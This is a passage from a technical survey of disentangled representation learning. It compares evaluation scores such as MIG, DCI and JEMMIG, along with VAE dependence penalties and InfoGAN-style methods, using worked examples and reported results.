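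Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, developed several information measures. Their JEMMIG score covers both modularity and compactness, and lower is better:

JEMMIG = H(v,z_a) − I(v;z_a) + I(v;z_b).

The first two terms equal H(v|z_a) + H(z_a|v), so the score penalises z_a both for missing information about the factor and for containing any other information. In the example where one latent variable encodes two bits, JEMMIG is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit for each factor, whereas a perfect representation would score 0. JEMMIG can also penalise useful precision. If the labels give only four positions but a latent variable distinguishes sixteen equally likely ones, the extra precision adds 2 bits to the score.

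Do and Tran also propose measures that need no labels. One of them, WSEPIN, uses I(x;z_i|all other latent variables), the information about the image x that only z_i supplies. WSEPIN rewards latent variables that are informative and do not repeat each other, but it does not measure whether they match the factors. If the factors are independent fair bits a and b, the latent variables a and a XOR b each supply 1 bit that the other lacks, as a and b would. MIG, which uses labels, is 1 for the latent variables a and b but 0.5 for a and a XOR b, because neither a nor a XOR b alone is informative about b.

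Hsu and colleagues propose InfoMEC, which measures the three properties separately. As *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes it, the modularity part arranges the normalised mutual information in a table, with a row for each latent variable and a column for each factor. It divides the largest value in each row by the row's sum and averages the results. Compactness does the same with the columns. Explicitness measures how well a chosen class of predictors, such as linear ones, can predict the factors from all the latent variables together. Like the Modularity score, the row ratio ignores how large the values are. Hsu and colleagues therefore remove inactive latent variables first, so the result can depend on which ones count as inactive.

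All these scores except WSEPIN and the explicitness part of InfoMEC compare a factor with one latent variable at a time, so they can miss information that several latent variables carry jointly. Suppose the factor is a fair bit v and the latent variables are v, an independent fair bit n, and v XOR n. Neither n nor v XOR n alone is informative about v, so the gap for v is 1, even though the two together also determine v.

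Tokui and Sato address this in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021). They look for a latent variable with as much unique information about the factor as possible, and treat redundant and joint information as signs of entanglement. In the example, the first latent variable adds nothing once the other two are known, so its unique information is zero. To avoid committing to one definition of unique information, they build their score from bounds. One lower bound follows from subtracting the equations of the decomposition:

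I(v;z_i) − I(v;all other latent variables) ≤ unique information in z_i.

Their approach also gives no credit for two identical copies of a factor, even though such copies are perfectly modular. It requires estimating the mutual information between a factor and many latent variables at once, which is hard with limited samples.

### How binning changes the scores

The original MIG uses the encoder's probability distribution and a full pass through the dataset. Carbonneau and colleagues note that most public implementations instead sort the values of each latent variable into bins, so published MIG scores are not always comparable.

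Equal-width bins can lower the score of a perfect representation. Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, and a latent variable represents them as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10. The latent variable identifies the factor exactly, but four equal-width bins put the first three values in the same bin. The estimated information falls from 2 bits to 0.811, and the gap from 1 to 0.41. Bins that each hold the same number of samples would avoid this error. *GDLAM* (2026), which tests representations of robot actions with MIG, DCI and the Modularity score, uses 20 such bins for each continuous variable.

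Narrow bins instead cause the overestimate for independent variables described earlier, which averages about 0.18 nats with 20 bins per variable and 1,000 samples. The factor's entropy is then 3.00 nats, so a perfect latent variable with an irrelevant runner-up would have a gap of about 0.94. Noise in the latent variables lowers the scores further by moving samples into neighbouring bins. Discrete latent variables, such as those in the model by Hsu and colleagues, largely remove the need to choose bins.

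### Correlated factors

Correlation between factors lowers MIG even for a perfect representation, because a latent variable that tracks one factor is also informative about the other. Suppose two binary factors agree with probability 0.9, and each of two latent variables copies a different factor perfectly. The matching latent variable carries 1 bit about the first factor and the other carries 0.531 bits, so MIG is 0.469. In simulations with continuous factors, Joshi and colleagues found that MIG fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99, although the latent variables matched the factors perfectly throughout.

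Conditioning on the other factors can correct this. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) measures the information a latent variable carries about one factor when all the others are known, and divides it by the factor's remaining uncertainty. In the binary example, the matching latent variable then scores 1 and the other scores 0. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) adjusts MIG by removing the information the factors share. Both corrections require knowing how the factors depend on each other, and conditioning on many factors leaves few samples for each combination of their values.

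The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be wrong in the opposite direction. It pairs each factor with one latent variable and averages the absolute correlations of the best pairing. Suppose the latent variables are v₁ + 0.5v₂ and 0.5v₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are factors with equal variance. MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. Of the 62 papers on related methods from 2020 to 2025 that Joshi and colleagues found, 25 used MCC and none used MIG.

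DCI's record on correlated data is mixed. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on such data in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), DCI detected entanglement between two variables that most other scores missed, according to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022). But Joshi and colleagues found that DCI's disentanglement score dropped close to zero even with moderate mixing, which makes it hard to tell a partly mixed representation from a useless one. T-MEX, a 2025 score based on tests of conditional independence, stayed near 1 for the perfect representation at every correlation they tried, but it did not detect when a missing factor was redundant.

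Joshi and colleagues illustrate such redundancy with an electrical circuit that has four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so a representation of only temperature and current loses no information. In their simulations, DCI's disentanglement score reflected the redundancy of a missing factor when a single other factor determined it, as temperature determines resistance. None of the scores reflected it when several factors jointly determined the missing one, as current and resistance determine voltage.

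### Factors that need more than one number

An angle is awkward to store in one latent variable, because 359° and 0° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Storing its cosine and sine instead avoids this problem. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this representation and two others in which each factor had two or four identical copies. All three are perfectly modular but not compact.

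| Score | Cosine and sine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI modularity, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEMMIG, rescaled so that 1 is best | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

MIG is zero in all three cases because it compares only the top two latent variables, which are equally informative. Only DCI's compactness score distinguishes two copies from four. SAP is 0.6 for the angle because a linear fit partly predicts the angle from its sine but not at all from its cosine, so this score does not reflect compactness.

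*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) spreads each factor over many coordinates, so the usual scores do not apply. It proposes changing the part of the representation that stands for one property and checking whether other properties of the generated image change. This works for any representation format but requires a model that can generate images.

### How far the scores agree

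In a large comparison of trained models, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) found that every score except Modularity correlated strongly with the others on dSprites and two variants of it, but only mildly on other datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed most closely on dSprites. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) cautions that such agreement does not prove that two scores measure the same thing. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that scores for different properties might agree because the number of latent variables constrains both modularity and compactness.

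Carbonneau and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score affects which model a researcher would select. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and the number of latent variables on Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often correlated weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Researchers using different scores would therefore have chosen different models, sometimes even when the scores were designed to measure the same property.

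Small test sets add further error. Joshi and colleagues found that MIG and InfoMEC's modularity score returned no value with 50 samples and needed about 500 to be reliable. MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83 when there were half as many latent variables as samples. The researchers recommend also calculating every score for a random representation of the same size, to show how much of a model's score could be due to chance.

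## Penalising dependence between latent variables

The simplest way to discourage dependence between a VAE's latent variables is to give the divergence term more weight. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced this method, which maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

with β above 1. With β = 1, it is the plain VAE.

Higgins and colleagues start with the problem of reconstructing the image as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit. The limit restricts how much information the latent variables can carry about the image. Because the prior consists of independent bell curves, they expected a strict limit to favour independent latent variables too. The best β depends on the dataset and the network, and nobody can calculate it in advance, so one has to try several values and compare the models, either by eye or with a score that uses some factor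 labels.

The β-VAE paper compared models by eye, varying one latent variable at a time and looking at how the generated image changed. It used β = 250 for CelebA's celebrity photographs, 20 for synthetic faces and 5 for chairs. On CelebA, β-VAE had separate latent variables for head angle, emotion and hair style, while in a plain VAE the angle changed together with emotion, glasses and gender. On chairs, β-VAE learned a latent variable for leg style, which InfoGAN, the main unsupervised alternative at the time, did not.

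Higgins and colleagues also report that β-VAE did much better than the alternatives on the β-VAE score, which they devised. But a model can score 100% while missing a factor. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) show a β-VAE that does this on dSprites (with shape left out of the test) while ignoring rotation.

A high β worsens reconstruction, and fine detail is lost first. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, the data are normal, and the decoder assumes pixel noise with a variance of 1. Two independent properties of the image contribute variances of 20 and 3. At the optimum, the squared error for each property equals β or the property's whole variance, whichever is smaller. With β = 1, both errors are 1, and the latent variables carry 1.50 nats about the first property and 0.55 about the second. With β = 4, the first error rises to 4 and the information falls to 0.80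 nats. The second property's variance is now less than β, so the latent variables no longer encode it and it disappears from the reconstruction. This loss does not improve disentanglement, because the two properties were already independent.

### Splitting the divergence into three parts

Chen, Li and colleagues, who proposed the MIG score in the same paper, trace the benefit and the cost of β to different parts of the divergence. They use the aggregated posterior, the distribution of the latent variables averaged over all N images in the dataset:

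q(z) = (1/N) Σ_n q(z|x_n).

The divergence, averaged over the dataset, is E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)]. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and Σ_j log q(z_j) changes nothing. Because the prior is a product of separate priors p(z_j), the terms then regroup as

E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/Π_j q(z_j)] + Σ_j E[log q(z_j)/p(z_j)]

= I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

I(x;z) is the information about the image that the latent variables carry and the decoder needs. TC(z) is the total correlation of the latent variables. The remaining sum measures how far the distribution of each latent variable, taken alone, is from its prior. β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, whereas Chen and colleagues' method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation.

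Two normal latent variables illustrate the difference. If their correlation is ρ, their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 gives −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.51 nats. Suppose each variable has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset, matching the prior, and independent encoder noise makes up 0.1 of the variance. The table compares this code with an uncorrelated one that has the same variances and noise. All values are in nats.

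| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the image | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| Total correlation | 0.51 | 0 |
| Mismatch with the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty in β-VAE, β = 6 | 13.82 | 13.82 |
| Penalty in β-TCVAE, β = 6 | 4.86 | 2.30 |

The β-VAE penalty is the same for both codes. When the encoder's noise is independent for each latent variable, I(x;z) + TC(z) equals the sum of the separate I(x;z_j), so removing the correlation turns 0.51 nats of repetition into 0.51 nats of new information. β-VAE can favour the uncorrelated code only because this extra information improves the reconstruction, whereas the β-TCVAE penalty itself favours that code.

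Penalising only total correlation should therefore harm reconstruction less. In the earlier example with variances of 20 and 3, a code with one latent variable per property has no total correlation, so both errors stay at 1 however high β is. The penalty still harms reconstruction when the most accurate code that the network can learn has dependent latent variables.

Kim and Mnih had the same idea independently. Their method, FactorVAE, takes the plain VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The plain objective already subtracts it once, so FactorVAE has the same objective as β-TCVAE with β = γ + 1. The two methods differ in how they estimate the penalty.

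### Estimating the penalty from one batch

Calculating q(z) exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset for every latent vector, and dSprites has 737,280 images. β-TCVAE uses minibatch-weighted sampling instead:

1. Draw M images at random, encode them, and sample one latent vector z for each.
2. For each z, compute its density under the encodings of all M images.
3. Add up the M densities and divide by NM. The logarithm of the result is the estimate of log q(z).
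4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each latent variable alone to estimate every log q(z_j).
5. Subtract the sum of the log q(z_j) from log q(z), and average over the batch.

For example, with 1,000 images and batches of 10, z might have a density of 5 under the encoding of its own image and almost 0 under the others. The true q(z) is then 5/1,000 = 0.005. A batch without that image would give an estimate near 0, and the logarithm of that estimate would be a large negative number. A plain average over a batch with the image gives 5/10 = 0.5, which is a hundred times too high. For the same batch, the weighted formula gives 0.0005, which is ten times too low.

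Chen and colleagues also derive a stratified version, which gives a vector's own image a weight of about 1/N. It would return 0.005 here. Its estimate of q(z) is unbiased, but the logarithm of that estimate is still too low on average. In preliminary experiments the stratified version performed about as well as the weighted one, so they kept the weighted one because it is simpler.

In *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018) object that β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate, which they describe as a lower bound on the total correlation. In fact the error can go either way, because the method underestimates log q(z) on average but also underestimates each log q(z_j), which it subtracts. If the encoder ignored the image, the true total correlation would be zero, yet with ten latent variables on dSprites the formula would return 9 × ln 737,280,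 or about 122 nats.

This matters less for training than it seems, because dividing by NM only shifts the estimate by a constant, which has no gradient. The remaining error is that each vector's own image counts for one part in M instead of one in N. Chen and colleagues used large batches to limit this error (2,048 images for dSprites), but found that smaller batches also worked on a dataset of synthetic faces. The estimate can therefore be used for training, but not to measure total correlation.

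Kim and Mnih had also tried a batch estimate. They computed q(z) from the encodings of one batch and evaluated it at latent vectors from other images. Even with 10,000 images in the batch, the estimated total correlation was negative, although the true value cannot be. This happened because encodings become narrow during training, and most of the vectors fell in the gaps between them. Taking the vectors from the same batch, as β-TCVAE does, fixed the problem, but the results in their experiments were no better than β-VAE's.

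### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

FactorVAE instead trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones. Each training step has four parts:

1. Encode a batch of images and sample a latent vector for each. These are the real vectors.
2. Update the VAE to raise its usual objective minus γ times the estimated total correlation.
3. Encode a second batch and shuffle the values of each latent variable separately across it. If the vectors are (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), one possible result is (2, 5), (3, 7) and (1, 6).
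4. Update the discriminator to give real vectors a high probability D(z) of being real, and shuffled vectors a low one.

As in MINE, the shuffled vectors come approximately from the product of the separate distributions, here the q(z_j). The estimate is

TC(z) ≈ E[ln D(z)/(1 − D(z))],

where the average runs over real vectors. If the latent variables are independent, the best discriminator can only guess. D(z) is then 0.5 everywhere and the estimate is zero. For the two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, the best discriminator gives the vector (1, 1) a probability of 0.72 and (1, −1) a probability of 0.03. The average log-ratio is then the true 0.51 nats.

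Kim and Mnih's discriminator, with six layers of 1,000 units, consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a higher γ, so the gradients were still useful. The underestimate may help explain why FactorVAE needed larger penalty weights. Its best settings on dSprites were around γ = 35 to 40, while Chen and colleagues used β = 6, which corresponds to γ = 5.

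Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary for disentangling independent factors but not sufficient. An encoder that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero, so they compare models at similar reconstruction error.

### What the original experiments found

Kim and Mnih tested both methods on dSprites and 3D Shapes with the FactorVAE score, which they introduced in the same paper. The scores and reconstruction errors in the table are averages for each method's best setting, over ten random seeds on dSprites. The log-likelihoods come from each method's model with the best disentanglement score, and from one plain VAE for comparison.

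| | β-VAE | FactorVAE | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: score | 0.73 | 0.82 | |
| dSprites: reconstruction error | about 45 | about 45 | |
| dSprites: log-likelihood | −46.1 | −51.9 | −43.3 |
| 3D Shapes: reconstruction error | 3,570 | 3,515 | |
| 3D Shapes: log-likelihood | −3,534 | −3,520 | −3,517 |

On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher score at the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's error was 1.5% lower. Both results support penalising total correlation alone, although the difference on 3D Shapes is small. The log-likelihoods are less consistent, since FactorVAE modelled the data better on 3D Shapes but worse on dSprites.

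Neither method recovered every factor. On dSprites, both recovered the two positions and size but struggled with rotation and shape. On 3D Shapes, the best single models scored a perfect 1.00, but across seeds both methods had trouble separating shape from size. The FactorVAE score is a weak basis for the comparison because representations that mix the factors can also get the maximum score.

Chen and colleagues used MIG to compare β-TCVAE with β-VAE, FactorVAE and InfoGAN over many random initialisations. They used dSprites and synthetic 3D faces that vary in lighting and two viewing angles. β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG, close to the best score by any method, but its runs below the median could still score poorly.

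In these tests, FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, even though Chen and colleagues tuned the weight of its penalty and trained it for twice as long. Kim and Mnih had found the reverse, but they used convolutional networks, whereas Chen and colleagues used fully connected ones. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the network as well as the penalty, and the discriminator seems to be the more fragile way to estimate the penalty.

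Chen and colleagues also plotted average MIG against average total correlation for different values of β, with 40 initialisations for each. The two had a strong negative correlation for β-TCVAE and a weaker one for β-VAE. This is good evidence that settings which lower total correlation tend to improve disentanglement on these datasets. Because the points are averages, they do not show that the run with the lowest total correlation is the most disentangled.

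Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments on the other parts of the divergence. In one, they removed the penalty on I(x;z), and in the other they replaced the fixed prior with a learned one, which has much the same effect as ignoring the mismatch. Neither change made a meaningful difference. So the information penalty does little harm at its normal weight, and the problem in β-VAE comes from multiplying it by β.

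They also sampled the faces unevenly, making the two viewing angles dependent or some combinations up to four times as common as others. β-TCVAE could still learn a disentangled model in every case, and its median was higher than those of β-VAE and InfoGAN, but it succeeded less often than with even sampling.

Chen and colleagues judged the results on realistic images by inspection. For chairs, β-TCVAE found the four properties that β-VAE had found (viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest), as well as material and the rotation of swivel legs. On CelebA, they identified 15 attributes, but some shared a latent variable. One variable controlled both moustaches and glasses, and another controlled both smiles and shadows.

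### Penalising HSIC instead of total correlation

HSIC requires neither the density q(z) nor a discriminator. Lopez and colleagues subtract λ times the HSIC of chosen latent variables from the VAE objective. For more than two variables, they use dHSIC, which extends HSIC to any number of them. They compute the penalty from the latent vectors already produced for each training batch. The bias of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size.

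Lopez and colleagues also suggest why latent variables become dependent even when they are independent under the prior. Suppose an image's brightness is the sum of two latent variables. For an image of known brightness, a high value of one implies a low value of the other. The usual encoder cannot represent this dependence because it adds independent noise to each latent variable. They expect a flexible network to compensate for the poor fit in ways that leave the latent variables dependent across the dataset.

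They tested this on simulated data from a linear model with normal variables, where the right answer can be calculated exactly. The plain VAE's two groups of latent variables were more dependent than they should have been. Over five seeds, the HSIC penalty gave the lowest dependence and the highest lower bound on the data's log-probability, ahead of β-VAE and β-TCVAE. However, correlation captures all the dependence between jointly normal variables, so this test does not show the advantage of using a kernel. It also did not measure whether each latent variable matched a factor.

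The paper's other uses of HSIC aim instead to make a representation independent of a known nuisance. One dataset has photographs of 38 people under 50 lighting conditions. Lopez and colleagues trained on 190 photographs, five per person, to learn a representation that identifies the person but is independent of the direction of the light. An earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, sorted the directions into five groups and matched the distribution of the latent variables across groups. Lopez and colleagues prove that its penalty is a special case of HSIC, with a kernel that only tests whether two groups are the same. With a smoother kernel, HSIC can use the exact direction.

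Lopez and colleagues also applied their method to single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Sequencing errors and sampling effects distort these measurements, and the team reports that its method recovered the biological signal better than the leading method of the time. Removing a recorded nuisance variable is easier than disentanglement because the researcher can specify what the latent variables should be independent of.

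*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) applies HSIC to single-cell data for a purpose closer to disentanglement. Its model splits the latent variables into a block for chosen concepts and a block for unknown factors, and penalises a normalised HSIC between the two blocks.

### Penalising covariance

A cheaper penalty uses only the covariances of the latent variables. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced this method, DIP-VAE. Its starting point is that q(z) should match the prior. Computing the KL divergence between them is impractical, so DIP-VAE matches only their covariances. The usual prior has variances of 1 and covariances of 0, and the penalty is

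λ_od Σ_{i≠j} C_ij² + λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)²,

where C is the covariance matrix. For two latent variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 if both weights are 1.

DIP-VAE has two versions, which penalise different covariance matrices. The covariance of z is the covariance of the encoder's means plus the average covariance of the noise the encoder adds. DIP-VAE-I penalises only the covariance of the means, while DIP-VAE-II penalises the full covariance. DIP-VAE-II works better when there are more latent variables than factors. DIP-VAE-I pushes the mean of every latent variable to vary with the image, so a surplus variable may encode part of a factor that another already represents. Under DIP-VAE-II, a surplus variable can reach the target variance of 1 through noise alone.

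Covariances are easy to estimate from a batch, whereas FactorVAE needs a discriminator network, which *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) describes as large. But covariance detects only linear dependence, so the penalty can miss a nonlinear relation such as the earlier one between X and X². Total correlation and HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would detect it.

DIP-VAE also has two weights to tune, and good values vary widely between datasets. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) used DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark, with a weight on the covariances that ranged from 0.01 for football statistics to 5 for gene-expression data.

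### Allowing dependence within groups

A total correlation penalty can discourage representations of a factor that needs more than one number, such as an angle stored as its cosine and sine. The cosine and sine are strongly dependent because their squares always add up to 1. The covariance penalty does not discourage this pair when the angle is uniformly distributed, because its cosine and sine are then uncorrelated.

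Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, relax the total correlation penalty for this kind of case. Total correlation splits exactly into the dependence between groups of latent variables and the dependence within each group:

TC(z) = TC(between groups) + Σ TC(within each group).

Their model, β-STCVAE, penalises only the dependence between groups of latent variables. With 12 latent variables, the groups can have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 members, and groups of one give β-TCVAE. They define granularity as the group size divided by the largest size allowed.

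They trained more than 100,000 models on five datasets, with 6 to 20 latent variables, five network sizes and three values of β, and averaged each result over 20 runs. For each network size, they looked for the granularity that gave the best lower bound on the data's log-probability. As the networks grew, the best granularity fell and then rose. β-STCVAE with a suitable granularity gave a better bound than β-TCVAE except in some settings on dSprites.

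Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the dependence between groups never exceeds the full total correlation, and a weaker penalty leaves more freedom to fit the data. But this effect would always favour the largest groups, so it does not explain the V shape. Chen, Xiang and Wang suggest that a small network needs several latent variables to represent one complete feature, a medium one can fit the feature into a single variable, and a large one learns features too complex for a single variable. They did not test this explanation separately. They also conclude from generated images that small groups favour simple features and large groups favour complex ones.

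β-STCVAE also had higher MIG scores than β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I, though its scores varied more. The comparison used eight groups of two numbers each and treated every group as one latent variable. A pair of numbers can carry more information about a factor than a single number can, which may account for some of the advantage. They included a β-TCVAE with 16 single latent variables, which equalises the total but not the size of each unit. Larger groups also give up some interpretability, because nothing in the penalty determines what each number within a group represents.

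## Maximising information between a code and the data

A total correlation penalty discourages latent variables from depending on each other. Another approach is to encourage dependence between chosen latent variables and the data, so that a second network can recover each of these variables from the image. The best-known method of this kind uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones, which makes the images more realistic.

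### How InfoGAN works

Nothing in a plain GAN determines how the generator uses each random number, so one number may affect several properties of the image. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the random input into noise z and a short code c, whose parts should each control one property. For handwritten digits, the code consists of two numbers between −1 and 1 and a category with ten equally likely values.

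The generator could ignore c and produce all the variation from z. InfoGAN therefore adds a reward of λ times I(c;G(z,c)), the mutual information between the code and the generated image. The distribution of c given an image is unknown, so InfoGAN trains a network Q to predict c and maximises the variational lower bound H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)]. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw c and z at random and generate an image x = G(z,c).
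2. Give x to Q and record the log-probability of the code that produced it.
3. Update the discriminator to separate generated images from real ones.
4. Update Q to predict c better, and update the generator both to make c easier to predict and to make the discriminator fail.

Q needs no labels, because its correct answer is the code that was given to the generator. Q also shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

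A code with ten equally likely categories has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the highest value the bound can reach.

### Measured results and selected pictures

When Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN on the MNIST digits, the bound quickly reached 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten equally likely categories, so the generated image determined the category almost perfectly. In a plain GAN trained with the same kind of network Q, the images contained little information about the code. Chen and colleagues also matched each of the ten categories to a digit and used Q as a classifier, with an error rate of 5%. This is a strong result for training without labels, although choosing ten equally likely categories already uses knowledge of the data.

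The rest of the evidence is pictures. On MNIST, one number changed the slant of the digits and the other their width, even when varied from −2 to 2, a wider range than in training. The pictures show separate codes for horizontal angle, elevation, lighting and face width on computer-generated faces, and for rotation and width on chairs.

For each factor in the face and chair pictures, Chen and colleagues chose the one of five runs whose results most resembled those of an earlier supervised method. They also changed the settings from factor to factor. For chairs, the weight on the continuous code was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The pictures show that InfoGAN can find these properties, but not how often it finds them or whether one model can separate them all.

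### Why high information does not separate the factors

Suppose the code consists of two independent fair bits, c₁ and c₂, and each image shows one of two shapes in one of two sizes. Generators A and B both use c₁ for the shape, but A uses c₂ for the size and B uses c₁ XOR c₂. Both produce all four combinations equally often, so the discriminator cannot distinguish their outputs. An image from either generator determines both bits of the code, so the mutual information is 2 bits for both. But with generator B, changing c₁ alone changes both the shape and the size.

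Scrambling the code in an invertible way does not change its mutual information with the data, because one can undo the scrambling. The parts of the code are independent in this example, so their total correlation is zero, which does not distinguish the two generators either.

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, point out that a fully entangled continuous code can even have infinite mutual information with the image, when the image determines a real number in the code exactly. They attribute InfoGAN's reasonable results to choices that keep training stable, in particular a Q that predicts each part of the code with a separate normal distribution of variance 1. With this Q, maximising the bound amounts to minimising the squared error of its predictions. (The appendix to the original InfoGAN paper instead describes a Q that also predicts the standard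 deviation.) When Lin and colleagues let Q predict a full covariance matrix, training broke down and the FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible with five codes.

A fixed variance still does not rule out scrambling. If Q can recover a scrambled code exactly, the squared error is zero, just as it is for a disentangled code.

### Limiting the information with IB-GAN

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, a method they first published in 2021, add an upper limit on the information. Bounding the information in the image directly would require a good model of how images are distributed. They avoid this by passing the random input z through a small encoder, which returns a noisy vector r, and generating the image from r alone. The image x cannot carry more information about z than r does, so

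I(z;x) ≤ I(z;r) ≤ E[KL(e(r|z) ‖ m(r))],

where e(r|z) is the encoder's distribution and m(r) is a fixed prior of independent bell curves. IB-GAN maximises the same kind of lower bound as InfoGAN, minus β times this divergence. The penalty has the same form as the one in β-VAE, but the encoder's input is a random vector instead of an image.

With β = 0, IB-GAN reduces to InfoGAN. With β = 1, the information fell almost to zero in the tests on dSprites, and the model behaved like a plain GAN. The best disentanglement scores came from β values between 0.071 and 0.212.

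Jeon and colleagues argue that limited information and an independent prior encourage each part of r to align with one prominent factor. In their training curves, different parts of r became informative at different times, which fits this account. However, the penalty depends only on the encoder, so if r carried the two bits of the earlier example, generators A and B would receive the same penalty.

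### Adding a contrastive test with InfoGAN-CR

InfoGAN-CR keeps InfoGAN's objective and adds a task. The generator produces two images whose codes have the same value in one part and vary independently in the others. Another network, H, predicts which part the codes share, and training adjusts both H and the generator to make this prediction more accurate. Lin and colleagues designed the task to reward codes whose effects are easy to notice and to tell apart.

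They prove that, with the best possible H, the task maximises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of image pairs. This divergence is the average KL divergence from each distribution to their mean, and it is also unchanged by invertible scrambling. In the example with two bits, the best H is correct 75% of the time for both generators, because it can recover the codes of both images and check which bit matches, and has to guess only when both match. Any advantage for generator A must therefore come from the limits of a real network, which presumably detects a shared shape more easily than a shared XOR.

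The task helped in practice. Lin and colleagues trained InfoGAN on dSprites for 288,000 batches, then continued training with and without the contrastive term. Averaged over ten trials, the FactorVAE score rose markedly when they added the term. The contrastive term worked poorly without InfoGAN's information term because the generator produced too little variety.

### Scores against VAEs

The table gives average FactorVAE scores on dSprites from the two papers. Lin and colleagues copied three of their scores from a 2018 draft of the IB-GAN paper.

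| Method | Jeon and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.80 (copied) |
| InfoGAN-CR | not run | 0.88 |
| β-VAE | 0.69 | 0.63 (copied) |
| β-TCVAE | 0.79 | 0.62 (copied) |
| FactorVAE, best setting | 0.81 | 0.83 |

In tests by Jeon and colleagues, IB-GAN clearly beat InfoGAN and roughly matched the two VAEs that penalise total correlation. InfoGAN-CR had the highest score, but its lead over β-TCVAE in the second column is unreliable because the β-TCVAE score of 0.62 was copied, and Jeon and colleagues later measured 0.79.

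InfoGAN's own score depends heavily on training choices. Kim and Mnih had found it far behind FactorVAE, and Lin and colleagues started from a reported score of 0.59. They raised it to 0.82 by changing the loss, the normalisation, the learning rates and the mix of codes. This gain of 0.23 is much larger than the 0.06 from adding the contrastive term. An earlier version of their paper reported a score of 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR over 12 runs. They then ran it 50 times, found that training occasionally failed badly, and revised the score to 0.88.

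Other scores are mixed. InfoGAN-CR scored 0.96 on Modularity and FactorVAE scored 0.79, but on MIG InfoGAN-CR scored 0.37 and FactorVAE's best was 0.43. InfoGAN-CR also had five codes, the true number of factors, while FactorVAE had ten latent variables.

The GANs have a much clearer advantage in image quality. Jeon and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images. Lower values are better. On CelebA, IB-GAN scored 7.4 and InfoGAN 9.3, while the best VAE scored 109.7. On chairs, IB-GAN scored 25.5 and the best VAE 44.7.

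The two kinds of model may also need different penalties. Lin and colleagues found that adding a total correlation penalty to InfoGAN-CR lowered its disentanglement score, and that adding the contrastive term to FactorVAE made no noticeable difference. They ran the first combination only four times and the second only twice, so the evidence is limited.

Lin and colleagues also propose ModelCentrality, a way to choose a model without factor labels. It treats each trained model's codes as the true factors, scores the other models against them, and selects the model that agrees best with the rest. From 76 InfoGAN-CR models, it selected ones with an average FactorVAE score of 0.92 and an MIG of 0.45. The method relies on good models resembling each other more than bad ones do, as they did in these tests.

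### Explaining the dependence among observed variables

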